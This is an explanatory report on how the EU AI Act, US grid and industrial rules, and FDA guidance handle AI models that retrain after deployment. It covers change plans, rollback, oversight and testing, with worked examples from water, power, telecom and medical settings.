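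Suppose a water company's model monitors pressure readings, warns of burst pipes, and retrains every week. The plan might allow retraining on the latest twelve months of readings from the same type of sensor if each new version detects at least 95% of 400 recorded bursts. A version that detects 384 (96%) can go into use. If the next version detects only 372 (93%), the provider must keep the old one or treat the new one as an unplanned change and check whether it still complies. Adding a different type of sensor would also fall outside the plan. Letting the model open and close valves would probably also change its intended purpose.

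The fixed minimum guards against the slow decline that Breck and colleagues warn about, in which each version is only slightly worse than the last. The Act does not explicitly prohibit a plan without a fixed minimum, but the provider would have to argue that the model still complied after a year of small declines.

Point 2(g) of Annex IV also calls for test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons, including reports on pre-determined changes. Because the provider must keep its documentation up to date, this could require someone to sign a test report for every retrained version, or only to sign the tests of the plan at the first assessment. Even on the stricter reading, the signer vouches for the test results and does not necessarily decide whether the version goes into use.

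### Feedback loops

Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' future inputs. They must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

The water company's model could easily create a feedback loop. Suppose it warns of a burst, and engineers lower the pressure in time to prevent it. The data then contain a warning with no burst, which looks like a false alarm. If the next version trains on that record, it learns to ignore the pattern that correctly triggered the warning. The company could prevent this by having engineers record why no burst followed, or by leaving such cases out of the training data.

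A load balancer has a similar problem, because its own offsets affect how busy each cell appears in next week's data. But Article 15(4) applies only if the load balancer is high-risk. It is also unclear whether "biased" covers every systematic error or mainly those that lead to discrimination, although the article deals with robustness in general.

### Human oversight covers use

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's FAQ likewise describes oversight as the ability to monitor systems "while they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected performance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These powers concern the system's operation and outputs, and do not include approving a new version before release.

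A lawyer could still argue that the duty to make oversight effective requires approval of the update. An engineer may have learned that the pressure model misses slow leaks, but this may no longer be true after the next retraining. Oversight measures must also be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy, and a model that updates itself every week is, in one sense, highly autonomous.

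But this argument probably doesn't show that a person must approve each update. The provider could meet the concern by telling staff when the model has changed and how its performance differs, without letting them veto the update. Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, so the lawmakers could have written a similar rule for model updates, but they didn't. And Article 43(4) allows for systems that change as they learn, without mentioning a person who approves each change.

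Article 17 is a better basis for change control because it requires the provider to have a quality management system, including procedures for managing modifications to the high-risk system. Those procedures could require approval by a named engineer or by an automatic gate, since the article does not specify who or what makes the decision.

### Does the Act require rollback?

Several duties apply once a system is in use, and some of them could lead to a rollback.

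| Duty | What the Act requires | Is it a duty to roll back? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (Article 15) | Resilience to errors and faults; backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve it | No, these plans are optional |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Automatic records of events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, normally for at least six months | No |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collection and analysis of performance data throughout the system's life | No, but it may show that a rollback is needed |
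| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | A report to the authorities, usually within 15 days | No |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Immediate action to make a non-compliant system comply, or to withdraw, disable or recall it | No, but a rollback may satisfy it |
| Suspension (Article 26) | The deployer stops using a system that may present a risk, and informs the provider and the authorities | No |

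Article 20 comes closest to requiring rollback. If a new version of the pressure model no longer complies, restoring the last compliant version would be an obvious remedy. But the provider could also switch the model off, and the article does not require it to keep an old version or rehearse a return to it. Switching the model off is a poor option for a water company that has removed its simpler pressure alarms. The duty to act also applies only when a version is non-compliant, so it does not cover one that is worse than its predecessor but still meets the requirements.

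The logging rules only partly support an audit trail. They do not expressly require each log entry to identify the model version, though without it a fault in a model that changes weekly would be hard to trace. The provider must describe relevant changes over the system's life in the technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years. An auditor may therefore need to match operating logs from one source with version records from another, and some of the logs may no longer exist by then.

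An outage may not count as a serious incident under the Act. For critical infrastructure, the definition covers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible, which the provider must report within two days. A day-long failure like the one at Rogers, which engineers reversed, would be serious but may not be irreversible. If a failed emergency call caused a death or serious harm to someone's health, the provider would have to report the incident on that ground, within ten days for a death.

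After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A scheduled retraining is not an investigation, so the rule may not cover it, but the retraining could replace the faulty version before anyone has examined it. A provider that wants to preserve the evidence should save a copy of the faulty version and pause retraining, which an operator needs to do before a rollback anyway.

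### The provider usually assesses itself

Under Article 43(2), the provider of a high-risk infrastructure system carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Omnibus notes that, within Annex III, assessment by an outside body currently applies only to biometric systems. The water company's vendor therefore writes the plan for future changes, judges whether the plan is adequate, and later decides whether each new version stays within it.

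National authorities can ask to see the documentation and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems built on general-purpose models, but leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities. Infrastructure systems also go into national registers instead of the EU database that covers most other high-risk systems. Outsiders might not read a change plan until after something has gone wrong.

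### Routine retraining and vendor updates

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, applies these rules to hypothetical cases. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. The paper recommends leaving routine changes outside the definition of substantial modification, and a narrow definition would benefit companies that frequently update AI products.

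In one case, an employer's personnel department periodically retrains a high-risk tool that ranks job applicants, using the latest twelve months of applications. The tool's accuracy may then shift slightly between demographic groups. The paper does not settle whether this is a substantial modification. It suggests that regulators look at whether a change adds functions that bring new risks, or significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret the system.

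For the pressure model, the districts with old iron mains could be the equivalent of a demographic group. If the plan had set a minimum only for the whole network, a version that did worse in those districts could still pass, although the company might have trouble showing that its first assessment had considered that drop in performance.

Legal duties also depend on who does the retraining. In CERRE's case, the employer retrains a tool it bought from a vendor. Under Article 25, a customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. A water company that retrained a purchased model outside the vendor's plan could therefore have to carry out its own conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must then share technical documentation and known weaknesses, and give access for testing. CERRE points out that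 the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the vendor about the modification.

In another version of the case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the hiring tool with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE's answer again depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. The exception for continued learning seems a poor fit here, because the vendor replaced the old model rather than letting it keep learning. The vendor would do better to argue that it had planned the replacement. But the vendor could not have tested a model that did not exist yet, so its plan could only specify the tests that the replacement must pass and what happens if it fails.

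Providers can decide how much to include in the first assessment, which CERRE describes as a strategic choice. A broad plan takes more work at the start but avoids reassessments later. It could also become so broad that it authorises almost anything, which would defeat its purpose. The paper suggests that regulators consider periodically reviewing the combined effect of many small updates that add up to a large one, but warns that this would raise compliance costs.

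In a staged release, a provider first tries an updated version on some users of a live service, and CERRE asks whether this trial counts as research or deployment. If it is deployment and the update is a substantial modification, the provider needs the new assessment before the first stage, even though the trial might have supplied useful evidence for that assessment. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. An operator could hardly obtain consent from everyone who might call 112 during a trial. A change planned in advance avoids this difficulty, so a provider that wants to release updates in stages has good reason to describe the stages in its plan.

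### When one planned update upsets another model

CERRE's most troubling case is a hospital with four high-risk AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and the third uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth manages beds based partly on the third system's output.

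The first vendor then retrains its model on a larger and more recent group of patients. The new version is more accurate for elderly people, and the vendor's plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the model now gives a "high-risk" score to a different set of patients. The second and third systems may therefore receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

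The same can happen with two linked models in a phone network. Suppose one model forecasts how many emergency calls each processing site will be handling in a minute, and a second model uses the forecast to route new calls. Each site can handle 100 calls at once. The forecasts have always been about ten too high, and the router has learned to allow for this. When the forecast is 95, the true figure is about 85, so the router sends 15 more calls and the site is full.

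Retraining then removes the forecaster's error. A forecast of 95 now means 95 calls, but the router still sends 15 more. The site gets 110 calls, ten more than it can handle, so ten callers wait or fail to get through. The forecaster's validation gate would have recorded the retraining as an improvement.

The Act does not clearly assign responsibility for this failure. The Commission's draft treats predicting network load as not high-risk, so the forecaster's provider may have no duty to plan or document the retraining. The router may well be high-risk, but nobody changed it. If the operator had assessed both models as a single high-risk system, the retraining would be a change to that system, and the plan would have to cover it. The operator or vendor therefore has some freedom to reduce its duties by assessing the models separately.

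Three other provisions narrow the gap. Article 15(4) requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring to include an analysis of such interaction where relevant, but monitoring finds the problem only after release. Article 25(4) requires the router's provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. That agreement could include notice before each retraining, but the Act does not require this, and it is unclear whether a forecast from a separate system counts as a component.

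An operator can deal with the problem by testing each new forecaster together with the router now in service, using recorded emergencies. The router's plan should also state the range and typical error of the forecasts the router can accept. Rolling back the forecaster may also require rolling back the router. If the router has since retrained on the new forecaster's accurate forecasts, restoring only the old forecaster would make the router send too few calls to each site.

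### Dates, old systems and missing guidance

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own legislation.

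Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A water company could install a self-updating pressure model in November 2027 and argue for years that weekly retraining leaves the design unchanged. A recital in the Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the test for substantial modification compares a change with the plan in the first conformity assessment, which an exempt system has never had. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, and this deadline could apply to some publicly run utilities.

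Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. If a system meets a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as in development. The quality management standard is relevant to how a provider organises change control, but standards on accuracy and robustness would be more useful for deciding what tests a retrained model has to pass.

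The Commission must publish guidance and a template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the infrastructure rules apply. It is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification, but had not published them when CERRE's paper came out in June 2026. Those guidelines could settle whether scheduled retraining counts as continued learning, how specific a change plan has to be, and who must test the combined system when one model supplies input to another.

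## Power grids and industrial plant: voluntary guidance, change-control standards and US state laws

Under the EU's AI Act, an electricity or water company with a high-risk model may have to describe future changes to it in advance, but the United States has no equivalent requirement. A US utility or factory that runs a self-updating model is covered by voluntary federal guidance and a few binding rules, most of which were written for other kinds of change.

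### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA issued guidance on AI in operational technology with Australia's cyber security agency and seven other bodies. Their advice on human involvement depends on how much the model controls. A passive system only makes recommendations, such as when to service a generator, and the agencies suggest putting these through the plant's existing change management process. An active system adjusts the physical process itself, and problems can escalate before operators notice. The agencies therefore advise limiting active control unless a person takes part in the decisions.

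They recommend extra care when AI updates control logic, the program in a controller that determines, for example, when a pump stops. Operators should use safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene.

This advice on control logic concerns the model's actions, though it could easily be mistaken for a rule on model updates. Suppose a model rewrites a controller's program so that a pump stops at 6 bar instead of 5. The advice applies because the model has changed another program. If the model instead retrains overnight and starts recommending 6 bar the next morning, the model itself has changed. The advice doesn't cover the retraining, although an engineer might still question the recommendation.

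The agencies mostly encourage model updates. They advise operators to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data" and to validate models in simulation before deploying them. A new AI system should be tried first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, which may include real hardware, before it enters production. The guidance doesn't specify whether every retrained version has to repeat that sequence, and a plant that retrains nightly could hardly run hardware tests each time.

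The guidance also doesn't set out a procedure for approving updates. It doesn't specify an approver or a pass mark, or call for a comparison with the previous version. It recommends safe operating bounds that would reveal drift or a harmful model change, but these would detect a bad version only after it was in use.

The agencies give more specific advice on rollback. Operators should maintain a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to restore a system from backup. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and their incident plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. An operator could follow all of this advice without keeping any old models, by falling back on conventional automation or manual control. However, the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills needed for manual control.

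Logs should let investigators trace AI decisions and distinguish the AI from ordinary users and machines. In the guidance's example of a maintenance model, the audit trail includes timestamps, inputs and outputs, but the example doesn't mention the model version.

When a vendor supplies the model, the agencies suggest that the contract specify when the operator can switch AI features off. They also want vendors to warn customers of any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Their list of contract terms doesn't include advance notice of a new model version or a right to delay one, so a buyer would have to add both.

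The document states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". The agencies also note that current AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing, which leaves plant operators with few technical standards to follow.

Some industrial plants do have a binding rule on changes. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires sites that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for changing their process technology and equipment. The procedures must address the technical basis of each change, its effect on safety and who authorises it. A retrained model that sets a reactor's temperature could fall under this rule. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, and a plant could argue that a new model version with the same inputs, outputs and limits qualifies. That argument would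 be stronger if the specification included a minimum accuracy and the plant had tested the new version against it.

### What the grid's change-control standard covers

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) notes that NERC can then enforce them under FERC's oversight, or FERC can enforce them independently.

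CIP-010 is the NERC standard for configuration changes. It covers computers that NERC classes as having a high or medium impact on the grid, along with certain associated equipment. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of the standard's next version, marks every change from the current text and so contains both. Under the current version, CIP-010-4, a utility must record a baseline configuration with five kinds of item:

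| Item in the baseline | Would new model parameters change it? |
|---|---|
| Operating system or firmware, with its version | Only if the parameters arrive inside a firmware update |
| Commercial or open-source applications, with their versions | Only if the retrained model comes as a new version of the application |
| Custom software | Unclear; the standard doesn't ask for a version |
| Network ports that other computers can reach | No |
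| Security patches | No |

If a change departs from the baseline, the utility must authorise and document it, and update the record within 30 days. It must work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and check afterwards that they still work. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change before using it in production, where technically feasible. The utility can run the test on a separate system that resembles the real one, or on the real one if it takes care to minimise harm.

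NERC's example of evidence that a change was authorised is a change request approved by a person or group with the authority to approve it. If a retrained model counted as a change, CIP-010 would therefore come close to requiring human approval of the update.

The standard doesn't mention model parameters, and the more natural reading is that it doesn't cover them. The baseline lists the applications on a computer, and an application reads its parameters from a file, as it reads other data. Control rooms load new data all the time, so authorising every new file would be impractical. However, parameters determine what a model does much as code determines what an ordinary program does, so a utility could reasonably list its parameter file as custom software. In a 2026 document on the standards' paperwork burden, FERC describes them as results-based and leaves the method of compliance to each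 utility. But a utility that listed the file would have to authorise every retraining, which gives it an incentive not to list it.

Even if parameters did count, the required tests would not catch an inaccurate model, because they cover security controls such as access restrictions and protection against malicious software. A forecasting model that predicted half the real demand would pass if it left those controls working. A utility that wants to test accuracy has to add that test itself, although it could record the result in the same change request.

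### The new version of CIP-010

FERC approved CIP-010-5 on 19 March 2026 in Order No. 919, as part of a package of 11 standards that accommodates virtualisation. Virtualisation lets one physical machine run several software-based computers, which operators can create, copy or delete as needed. A fixed baseline for each device suits such systems poorly. *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the new approach as focusing less on individual hardware and more on overall architecture and security outcomes.

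The new standards become mandatory in 2028, but utilities can adopt them earlier on one of three dates. FERC's order approving them took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The first early adoption date was six months later, so some utilities may already be using the new standards.

The final draft of CIP-010-5 drops the list of baseline items and instead requires a utility to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of at least one technical security control. This makes it clearer that the standard doesn't require authorisation for retraining a load forecaster, because a forecaster isn't a security control.

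The draft's examples of changes that may need authorisation include changes to the configuration of malicious-code prevention and security alerts. A utility might therefore have to authorise the retraining of a model that detects intruders or malicious software, but not of one that helps decide how many power stations to start.

Under the draft, a person need not approve each change. It accepts "change records authorizing systems to automate changes" as evidence of authorisation. This is a form of pre-authorised change plan, but the draft doesn't specify how narrow the authorisation must be or when it expires. A utility that used one for a self-updating intrusion detector would have to decide which data and tests the authorisation covers.

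Rollback appears in the draft only as an example. After a change, the utility must verify that the change has not harmed the altered security controls. Its records may show that the controls still worked, or that staff corrected them or reversed the change. Another NERC standard, CIP-009, requires recovery plans for covered systems, including backups of the information needed to restore them. Those backups could include old model parameters, but CIP-009 is about restoring failed systems, and a badly retrained model usually keeps running.

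### Machine learning in the control room

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes how machine learning can improve forecasts and give operators real-time recommendations. An operator who receives such a recommendation still makes the final decision, but may have only a few minutes to make it and no independent forecast to compare with the model's.

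NERC's recent work on AI concentrates on attackers. In 2025 it reviewed whether its security standards still covered emerging risks, including AI. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, lists 21 risks as ranked by an industry survey with 88 responses. "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Capabilities" came 18th, below drones and insecure protocols. The list does not include models that go wrong after routine retraining, with no attacker involved. The resulting recommendations include stronger log-ins, encrypted communications and cloud services, but none deals with approving or testing model updates.

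The review found that the standards were falling behind. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment "is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". A growing share of the grid's equipment also lies outside the high- and medium-impact categories, so even if CIP-010 were revised to cover model parameters, it would not apply to models running on that equipment.

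NERC's continuing cloud project could affect models that vendors host in the cloud. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards that would run alongside the existing ones and better suit cloud and third-party systems. NERC gave the project high priority and took informal comments on it until 21 August 2026. A useful provision for self-updating models would have vendors notify the utility before changing a version, since the utility must still show compliance even when a vendor operates the system.

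Texas RE (2026), the regional body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, held an information session in March on AI in grid operations and how to reduce its risks. Such sessions may influence what utilities do, but they create no duties.

HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's blog post, argues that NERC did not design the CIP standards for AI that keeps learning or changes often. HSI has a commercial interest in utilities' worries about compliance, but the text of CIP-010 supports its point. The post suggests that utilities ask who approves the models they use in operations and how they validate a model's accuracy against the physics of the grid, which matters a good deal for a load forecaster.

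### Montana, California and Washington

Montana's Right to Compute Act mainly limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computers and software, but it also has a section on AI in critical infrastructure. As introduced in January 2025, the bill would have required operators to be able to turn off an AI system's control over infrastructure and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

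The original text, published by the Montana Legislature (2025), also required operators to review and test a risk management policy every year. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the AI. This would have been a rollback requirement, though to people or other equipment rather than to an earlier version of the model.

The governor signed a much weaker version on 16 April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", a requirement the signed version dropped. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". In doing so, the deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management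 Framework from the US standards agency NIST. The law also names an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

The enacted section has no rule on approving the model's actions or updates. It requires no tests or annual review, and it allows the system to operate before the policy exists.

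Montana's definition of critical AI may exclude many models. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines critical AI as AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but doesn't explain what makes a decision consequential. It excludes AI that performs a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to such a decision. A load forecast that operators use to decide which power stations to run could well be preparatory.

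California's SB 833, a 2025 bill, would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor AI systems in real time, and review and approve the actions they proposed before those actions took effect. The bill did not become law in 2025. Its approval rule covered a model's actions, not its updates, and it would not have applied to privately owned utilities, which supply most Californians with electricity.

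NIST's framework, which Montana's law cites, comes closer to change control because its recommended plans for monitoring AI after deployment include change management, incident response and recovery. NIST has also been working on a profile, a version of the framework adapted to critical infrastructure. Both are voluntary. A profile could describe in detail how a utility should approve and reverse a retrained model, but a utility would have to follow it only if a regulator or a contract required it. Montana's law requires deployers to consider the framework but not to follow all of it.

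The main federal AI bills before Congress in December 2026 are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A utility's forecasting model is far smaller and more specialised, so these bills are unlikely to affect how the utility retrains it.

### A load forecaster that retrains every night

Suppose a utility uses a model to forecast the next day's electricity demand, and operators use the forecast to decide which power stations to have ready. Software retrains the model each night, mainly on the latest week of data, and deploys the new version before the morning shift.

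One week, the data feed from a district with 12% of the utility's demand fails and reports zero. Demand the next day will peak at 10,000 megawatts, which the old version forecasts correctly. The new version has learned from the faulty data and forecasts 8,800. If operators add a reserve of 1,000 megawatts to that forecast, they will have 9,800 available, 200 too few.

They would probably notice during the day and start extra plants or buy power from neighbours, so the usual result would be a large bill. In a severe cold spell, however, the utility may have no spare plants or imports and might have to cut off some customers.

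None of the rules would reliably keep this version out of the control room:

| Rule | Is it binding? | Would it stop the bad version? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | Perhaps, if the utility tests each version in simulation and has set suitable thresholds |
| CIP-010-4 | Yes, for covered systems | Probably not; new parameters probably aren't a change, and the tests cover security |
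| CIP-010-5 | Yes, from 2028 or on early adoption | No; the forecaster isn't a security control |
| NERC's TOP-002 | Yes | No; it requires a plan for the next day but doesn't say how to test the forecast |
| Montana's law | Yes, in Montana | No; it requires only a policy, and may not cover forecasts |

CIP-010 may not apply to the forecaster. NERC's definition of the systems the standard covers depends on whether their failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, and a forecast for tomorrow normally wouldn't. A forecaster on the control room's protected network could still fall under the standard as associated equipment. But if the utility trains and runs the model on its office network and sends only the forecast to the control room, no software in the control room changes.

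TOP-002, a standard on operations planning, requires the organisation that balances supply and demand in an area to have a next-day plan that addresses expected demand and reserves. The utility in the example has such a plan, but it is based on the wrong number.

That leaves the utility's own validation gate, and a poorly designed one would make matters worse. Suppose it tests both versions on yesterday's data and releases the one with the smaller error. The broken feed has affected those data too, so they show a peak of 8,800 megawatts when the real figure was 10,000. Against these faulty data, the new version appears perfect and the old version about 14% too high, so the gate releases the bad version.

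Comparing demand with supply would expose the error. Apart from losses in the wires, the electricity that customers use must equal what local power stations generate plus net imports. The utility measures generation and net imports separately from the district feeds, so the comparison would show that the feeds' demand total was 1,200 megawatts too low. The software could then stop the retraining until someone repaired the feed.

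The gate could also run both versions on the same weather forecast for tomorrow and compare their predictions. With identical inputs, any difference must come from the retraining. If the utility held back any version that differed from its predecessor by more than 3%, it would catch the drop from 10,000 to 8,800. But five successive cuts of 2.9% would pass, and together they would lower the forecast by almost 14%. The utility should also compare each new version with one from a month earlier, and test it separately on past heatwaves and cold spells.

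Human approval is much more practical here than in a phone network. Reviewing one model for 15 minutes every day would take about 91 hours a year, compared with 500 hours a week for the phone network operator with 2,000 models. Waiting for the review also does little harm, because yesterday's version will usually be almost as accurate as today's. The utility could keep using the old version until an engineer on the morning shift checks the test results and releases the new one. If both versions have learned from bad data, the utility needs a third option, such as the demand on a similar past day, adjusted for the weather.

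## Medical devices: the FDA's advance approval of model updates

A US utility can retrain its load forecaster every night without asking a regulator, but a company that sells an AI medical device usually needs the FDA's authorisation before the device goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that later changes generally need a follow-on submission too. A model that improves with each batch of new data could therefore need a submission for every version.

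Manufacturers can now also send the FDA a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can decide for itself to release any new version that follows the plan, without a further submission.

### Law, guidance and the plan itself

The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It exempts a change from a new submission if the change is consistent with an authorised plan and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA can require the plan to cover labelling, performance requirements for new versions, and notification if the device does not work as intended after a change.

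The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), finalised that December, explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance under the same title the following August, and the plan it describes still has three parts. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the reissue also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA describes the plans in slides as "an optional mechanism".

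Once the FDA has authorised a plan, a manufacturer may still skip a planned change or make a separate submission for it. But according to the 2024 text, if the manufacturer releases a significant change without following the plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

A separate, binding rule, the FDA's quality system regulation, requires manufacturers themselves to review and approve changes to a device's design and to document the approvals. Since February 2026 the regulation has relied on an international standard, ISO 13485, whose requirements the FDA considers substantially similar to the earlier ones. The regulation comes close to requiring a person to approve the update, at least where staff release each version. Where software releases the versions, the manufacturer would presumably argue that its approval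 of the plan covers all of them, and the guidance does not settle whether that is enough.

### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type to improve accuracy, making the device compatible with another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group among the patients the device already serves. The description should also state how often the manufacturer expects to update the model, which could be once a year or continuously.

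The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four elements:

| Element | What the manufacturer describes | A question from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data come from, who decides the correct answers, and how test data stay separate | How will the data stay relevant as patients and equipment change? |
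| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and how | Does retraining start on a date, after a certain amount of new data, or when drift appears? |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, pass marks, sample sizes and statistical tests | Could a gain on one measure come with an unacceptable loss on another? |
| Update procedures | How a new version reaches devices, how users learn of it, and how the manufacturer monitors it | How will the manufacturer respond if a version performs worse than earlier ones? |

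Developers should have no access to the test data while they build the model, and those data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. This is much stricter than 3GPP's standard, which lets the same software train the model and choose the test data. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent bias if it uses a test set repeatedly. A developer who sees the score after every attempt may choose the version that happens to suit the patients in that test set.

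The performance evaluation should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original guards against the slow decline that Breck and colleagues describe.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias against groups of patients. It also covers how the changes affect one another, their combined effect, and any effects on the device's other functions or hardware. One question in the guidance is whether the manufacturer needs to test a new version together with other equipment that supplies its inputs or uses its outputs. Such testing would help in a hospital with linked models like the one in CERRE's example, although no manufacturer could test every combination that hospitals might buy.

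### Automatic updates and local versions

A plan has to state whether updates will be automatic or manual. In an automatic update, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, software puts the change into use by itself. A manual update involves some human input, action, review or decision. An update could therefore count as manual because a hospital technician installs it, even if nobody has examined the new model.

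The FDA does not prohibit automatic updates, but it promises only to consider plans that include them. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on what automatic updates may change and discuss them with the agency before applying. None of the guidance's examples describes a fully automatic update. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, notes that manufacturers generally lock the models they sell, so in practice these plans mostly govern updates that people start.

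The plan must also distinguish global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which may differ by hospital or patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition, and releases the new version only at the sites where it applies.

Local versions may suit local patients better, but they are harder to test. If a hospital has records of 40 emergencies and its version detects 36 of them, the 95% margin of error on that 90% detection rate is about nine percentage points. With 2,000 emergencies from 50 such hospitals, the margin would be just over one point. A local version could therefore be noticeably worse than the old one without the hospital's own data showing it.

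### From proposed change to release

One hypothetical device in the guidance is alarm software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the new version must reduce them significantly while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points.

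The manufacturer collects data as the protocol specifies, sets the test patients aside and retrains the model. In 2,000 test episodes, the original detects 1,800 and the new version 1,790. The original detects 60 episodes that the new version misses, and the new version detects 50 that the original misses. Sensitivity falls by an estimated 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 0.5. Even a loss of 1.5 points is within the margin, so the new version passes on sensitivity. False alarms also fall significantly, from ten to seven per 100 patient-hours.

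The manufacturer then updates the labelling, informs users, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version without needing to ask the FDA.

With only 100 test episodes, the new version might have failed. Suppose the old and new versions each detect 90, including five that the other misses. The estimated loss is zero, but the interval runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about six, so the manufacturer can't rule out a loss of more than three. Under this kind of test, a new version can fail because there is too little data. A simple score threshold, like the one in 3GPP's loading policy, would let it through.

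In the FDA's variation on this example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission, however good they are.

An update can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer changes how it is tested. Suppose the protocol required a panel of doctors to decide which episodes were real, but the manufacturer relied on ward notes instead. Even if it retrained the model as planned, it would not have the evidence the FDA had agreed to. For this reason, the manufacturer in the ventilator example needs a new submission if it has to use a different standard for the correct answers.

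### Notice, version records and failed updates

Staff learn when to trust a device's alarms, so they need to know when an update changes how those alarms behave. The FDA recommends labelling that tells users the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The FDA also asks whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update or opt out of the update, but it does not insist on either.

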